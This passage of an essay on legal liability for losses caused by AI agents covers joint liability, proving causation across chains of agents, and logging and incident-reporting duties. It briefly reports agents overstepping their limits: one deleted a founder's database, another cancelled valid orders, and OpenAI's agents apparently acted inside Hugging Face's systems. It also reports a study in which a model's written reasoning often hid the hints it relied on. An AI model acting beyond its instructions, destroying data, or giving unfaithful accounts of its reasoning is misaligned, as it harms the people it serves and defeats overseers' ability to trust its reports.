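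Joint liability would let customers claim their whole loss from either company, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for the kinds of harm it covers. British law has a similar rule for credit cards. If a seller breaks its contract on a purchase costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, the card company is also liable.

If the shop could pay only £40,000, the developer would have to pay the other £160,000. If 1,000 shops of that size had no caps, the developer would expect ten such nights a year, costing it £1.6 million. Caps for all the shops would cost it £500,000 and keep losses small enough for the shops to pay themselves. The developer would therefore have good reason to provide the caps and check that shops used them, even though the shops had the cheaper precaution.

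Developers might instead raise prices for everyone or refuse to sell to small shops. Joint liability also does little for customers if the developer is a start-up with no money. Kolt similarly worries that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care might lead large developers to leave that market to smaller companies with less reliable products. A fairer version of joint liability would make the developer pay the unpaid part only if it had failed to provide a working cap or had hidden a known fault. But customers would then have to prove one of these, which joint liability is supposed to spare them.

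A third possibility is a no-fault compensation scheme, which Haykel calls the "net". It would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. But if every business paid the same into the fund, none would save money by being careful.

Better claims data would make it easier to choose between these rules. For each loss, insurers would need to record the model and its version, the limits in place, the number of people affected and how much each party paid. They would also need to know how many similar businesses had no losses. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, 1,000 shops would have about ten losses a year, and at 2 per cent they would have about 20. A few years of records from a single large insurer could therefore be enough to tell the two rates apart.

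If most losses happened at shops without caps, that would favour holding deployers liable. If one version of a model failed at many shops with sensible limits, the developer should bear more of the loss. Frequent unpaid claims against small businesses would strengthen the case for compulsory insurance or joint liability. Insurers have commercial reasons to keep claims records private, so a regulator would probably have to require them to share the data.

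## Whether the cause of a harm can be proved afterwards

Claims data help in choosing a liability rule only if somebody knows what caused each loss, which can be hard to find out when an AI agent is involved. A retailer can ask a night clerk why he cancelled a valid order, but if an agent cancels it while nobody is watching, the retailer has only whatever records its software kept.

The law depends more on reconstructing events afterwards when a business checks less beforehand. Dividing a loss according to fault requires evidence of who was at fault. A careful business needs that evidence as much as a victim does, because it may have to prove that its limits on the agent were switched on. Ferguson's remark that audit trails show what really happened applies only if someone kept an audit trail.

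### What a claimant has to prove

The retailer's 4,000 customers could bring their contract claims without a log, because they wouldn't have to prove which piece of software went wrong. Claims based on fault are harder, both for the retailer suing the model company and for a victim who had no contract with anyone involved.

In a negligence claim, the claimant usually has to show a probability above 50 per cent that the loss would not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care.

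That test can fail when any of several companies could have caused the harm. Suppose carelessness at one of three companies caused the cancellations, and the probabilities, based on the evidence, are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The claimant loses against all three, even though one of them is certainly responsible, because none of the probabilities is above 50 per cent.

Courts sometimes relax the test. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired at the same time and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from, so the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. But the companion knew who had fired and could show that both had been careless, whereas a customer may not know how many companies' agents handled an order. The EU's Product Liability Directive also eases the burden of proof, through disclosure and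 presumptions, but not for purely financial losses like these.

### One blank stock figure

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that liability rules assume a single agent with a known developer. Newer systems often have a coordinating agent that divides a job among specialist agents, which other companies may have built. An error can then pass through several companies' software.

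| Step | System | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The retailer's warehouse software | A failed overnight count | A blank stock figure for every kettle |
| 2 | Stock agent, built by company X | The blank figure | "None in stock" |
| 3 | Order agent, built by company Y | "None in stock" | 4,000 cancellations |
| 4 | Messaging agent, built by company Z | The list of cancellations | 4,000 emails saying the kettles have sold out |

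If any of the first three steps had gone differently, the customers would have got their kettles. All three are therefore causes, and the parties are left to argue about who was careless. Company X can say that the retailer should not have sent it a blank. Company Y can say that it was entitled to trust the stock figure, and the retailer can reply that a competent agent would have queried a whole range of kettles selling out at once.

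By morning the warehouse has repeated its count and overwritten the blank. If company X kept no record, the surviving evidence begins at step 3, when company Y's agent cancelled orders for kettles that were on the shelves, so company Y looks responsible for all of the harm.

A longer chain of handoffs is more likely to have a gap in its record. If each handoff has a 90 per cent chance of leaving a usable record, and the chances are independent, a chain of four handoffs has a complete record 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and a chain of ten has one 35 per cent of the time.

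The order agent may also have picked the stock agent by itself that night. Srinivasan points out that in that case no person chose the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. American product liability law has rules for companies that assemble a product from other firms' components, but those rules assume that the assembler selected the components in advance.

She proposes a legal duty to record, for every handoff between agents, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because a victim can't work out whom to sue from even a complete record of an anonymous agent's mistakes. Much of the technology exists already. Anthropic and Google have published protocols for communication between agents and other systems, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common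 formats for recording what agents do.

Srinivasan suggests several ways to divide the loss, including a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer (company Y in the example) bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would give company Y a good reason to work only with agents that keep records. It would also make company Y pay for company X's mistake if company X refused to hand over its records, so company Y would need a contractual right to them. Such a right is hard to arrange when company Y's agent chooses partners during the job.

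### Logs and incident reports under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires records only for high-risk systems, so the postponement of the high-risk rules has delayed these duties too.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Developer | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Developer | The same dates |
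| 26(6) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Deployer | The same dates |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to national regulators | Developer | In practice, probably the same dates |

The part of the Act that contains Article 73 generally applies from 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates, so developers will probably have little to report before then.

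Article 12 requires the log to capture events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the developer and deployer to monitor it. It doesn't require a record of every action. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. An investigator would want the equivalent for a recruitment agent, but the Act leaves those details to technical standards. Nannini and colleagues identify two relevant draft standards, one covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covering only AI logging.

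The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue. An injured person has three years under the Product Liability Directive, and a customer in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. If an agent rejected a job applicant in January and the applicant learned in September that it had been marking down older people, the employer could already have lawfully deleted the log. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, but a company worried about lawsuits may prefer the minimum.

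A developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Financial loss alone does not count, so the cancelled orders would not qualify even if the agent were high-risk.

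Article 73 also protects evidence. The developer must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This may be the article's most useful rule for an agent that the developer updates every few weeks. However, the reports go to regulators, and victims have no automatic right to read them.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The EU's code of practice gives these developers five days to report a serious cyber security breach. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents in Hugging Face's systems were its own, so the five days would have run out on 25 July. The wider dispute about the AI Office's powers includes whether the duty covers a model still in testing.

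### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain is planning its own duties for AI incidents through a bill on the security of essential and digital services. In February, Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, moved an amendment that would have required companies to state in their incident reports whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in "autonomous or adaptive systems", including failures they had contained (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

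The government took up a similar idea in the autumn. In the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that government must be able to "establish quickly what has gone wrong" when agents act beyond their instructions. Narayan added that ministers were considering how companies could identify and report near misses. The government proposed a new clause on 19 October, and the House of Lords added it to the bill a week later.

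The clause leaves most of the detail to regulations that ministers will make later, after consulting industry. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents occur and preventing repeats. On that description, the clause would apply to a cyber security incident involving AI, but not to an agent that only loses a customer's money. The regulations will presumably set how serious an incident must be for the clause to apply.

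The planned duties include notifying others and preserving evidence. Preserving evidence would probably help victims more than notifying others, because evidence can disappear within hours, as the blank stock figure did.

For significant incidents generally, the bill would require a company to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Digital service providers, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems would then have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them. The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, but a 24-hour limit for OpenAI would not have started until it knew that its own agents were involved.

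The inspection powers have attracted the most criticism. Before the Lords debate, Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the bill would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusing. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill simply because an energy company used its model. Smith also worries about delays, citing research that found companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States.

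Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, since the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments. The figure on delays is weak evidence about this clause, because companies made those decisions before it existed. Without inspection powers, an investigator has to rely mostly on an AI company's own account of what happened inside it.

The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and that the Lords are due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. Once law, it will cover only essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water, along with certain digital companies and their critical suppliers, so it will not apply to a shop that sells its own kettles online.

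### What a log needs to contain

No law in Britain or the EU would therefore make the retailer keep a full record of its order agent's work. If it kept one anyway, these entries would settle most of its dispute with the companies that built the agents.

| What the log records | What the parties can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The name, version and maker of each agent and model | Whom to sue, and whether an update came just before the fault |
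| The retailer's standing instructions and that night's task | Whether anyone told the agent to cancel the orders |
| The permissions and limits in force, and who last changed them | Whether the retailer had set a cap, or had switched one off |
| The data the agent read, as they stood at that moment | Whether the stock figure was already blank |
| Everything that passed between agents | Where the error entered the chain |
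| Each cancellation, with its time and the order system's response | How many orders the agent cancelled, and how fast |
| Alerts, approvals and attempts to stop the agent | What the staff knew and how quickly they acted |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends logging agents' activity and making each action traceable to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Tracing actions is harder if several agents share one password, because the log then shows only that the password was used.

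The retailer also needs to show that it hasn't edited the log. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length and gives a completely different code if one character changes. Altering entry 500 therefore changes every fingerprint after it. If the retailer sends its latest fingerprint to an outside company every hour, it can't change the night's records the next morning without being detected. The method doesn't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or an action that the software never recorded.

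### Why the model did it

Even a complete log may not show why the model chose an action. It records the model's inputs and outputs, but nobody can yet reliably translate the billions of calculations between them into reasons.

An agent's later explanation of its actions can't settle what caused the harm. PocketOS's founder published what he called a written confession from the agent that had deleted his database. A model writes such a text after the event, from the record available to it, and the text can be plausible but wrong. The reasoning that many models write out before they act is better evidence but still incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may differ.

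Courts can often decide what caused a harm without knowing how the model's inner workings led to the agent's action. In the kettle case, company Y could rerun its order agent with the inputs from the log, then again with the stock figure corrected. If the agent cancelled the orders in 95 of 100 runs with the false figure, "none in stock", and in no runs with the true one, the false figure almost certainly caused the cancellations.

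A rerun requires the same version of the model and any notes the agent had built up from earlier work. The developer may have replaced or withdrawn that version, so a duty to preserve evidence should cover the model as well as the log. If six months of notes are missing, the rerun may in effect test a different agent, which makes Nannini and colleagues' warning about agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced relevant here.

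In some other claims, the reason for a decision matters more. A rejected job applicant may need to show that age influenced the decision. The log of one rejection is unlikely to prove that, but an expert with 2,000 such logs could compare older and younger applicants with similar experience.

### Privacy, cost and control of the records

A log good enough to use as evidence in court also contains a lot of private information. A retailer's log would include customers' addresses and complaints, and perhaps details they mentioned about their health. A personal agent's log could record much of its user's life, and anyone who stole it would get all of that information. European and British data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

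A business can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of its records for different periods. The retailer might delete the text of customers' messages after six months but keep the times, order numbers, stock figures and limits for six years, and suspend deletion when a dispute begins. The remaining records would be enough to explain the cancelled orders, but less useful in a dispute about what the agent had promised a customer, because the evidence would be in the deleted messages.

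The cost of storage is a weaker objection. At 20 cancellations an hour, the retailer's agent would make about 175,000 a year. At 200 kilobytes each, the records would take up about 35 gigabytes and cost less than £1 a month to store at 2p a gigabyte. Reading them is much more expensive. An expert charging £150 an hour would cost £6,000 for 40 hours on the log, which makes sense in a dispute over £200,000 but not for one customer who has lost £50. Small claims therefore need either a rule that doesn't depend on the cause or a regulator that investigates once for everybody.

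The most serious objection is that the company with the log is often the one with the most to hide. Some evidence usually exists elsewhere. Customers have their cancellation emails, the payment company has records of its refunds, and Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from its own evidence. But the retailer may be the only one that knows somebody switched off the cap at midnight.

Courts have long drawn conclusions against people who withhold evidence. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. When the goldsmith didn't produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. The modern American rule is more lenient towards companies that lose electronic records. A federal court can let a jury presume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side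 of them.

Neither rule deals well with a company that never switched logging on, because it has withheld and destroyed nothing. If the law punishes only destruction, a cautious lawyer may advise a business to record as little as possible. A duty to keep records therefore needs a consequence for not having them. For example, if a retailer can't show that its cap was on, the court could assume it was off. A retailer that lost its log in a disk failure would then sometimes pay for another company's mistake, but it could avoid that fairly cheaply by keeping a second copy elsewhere.
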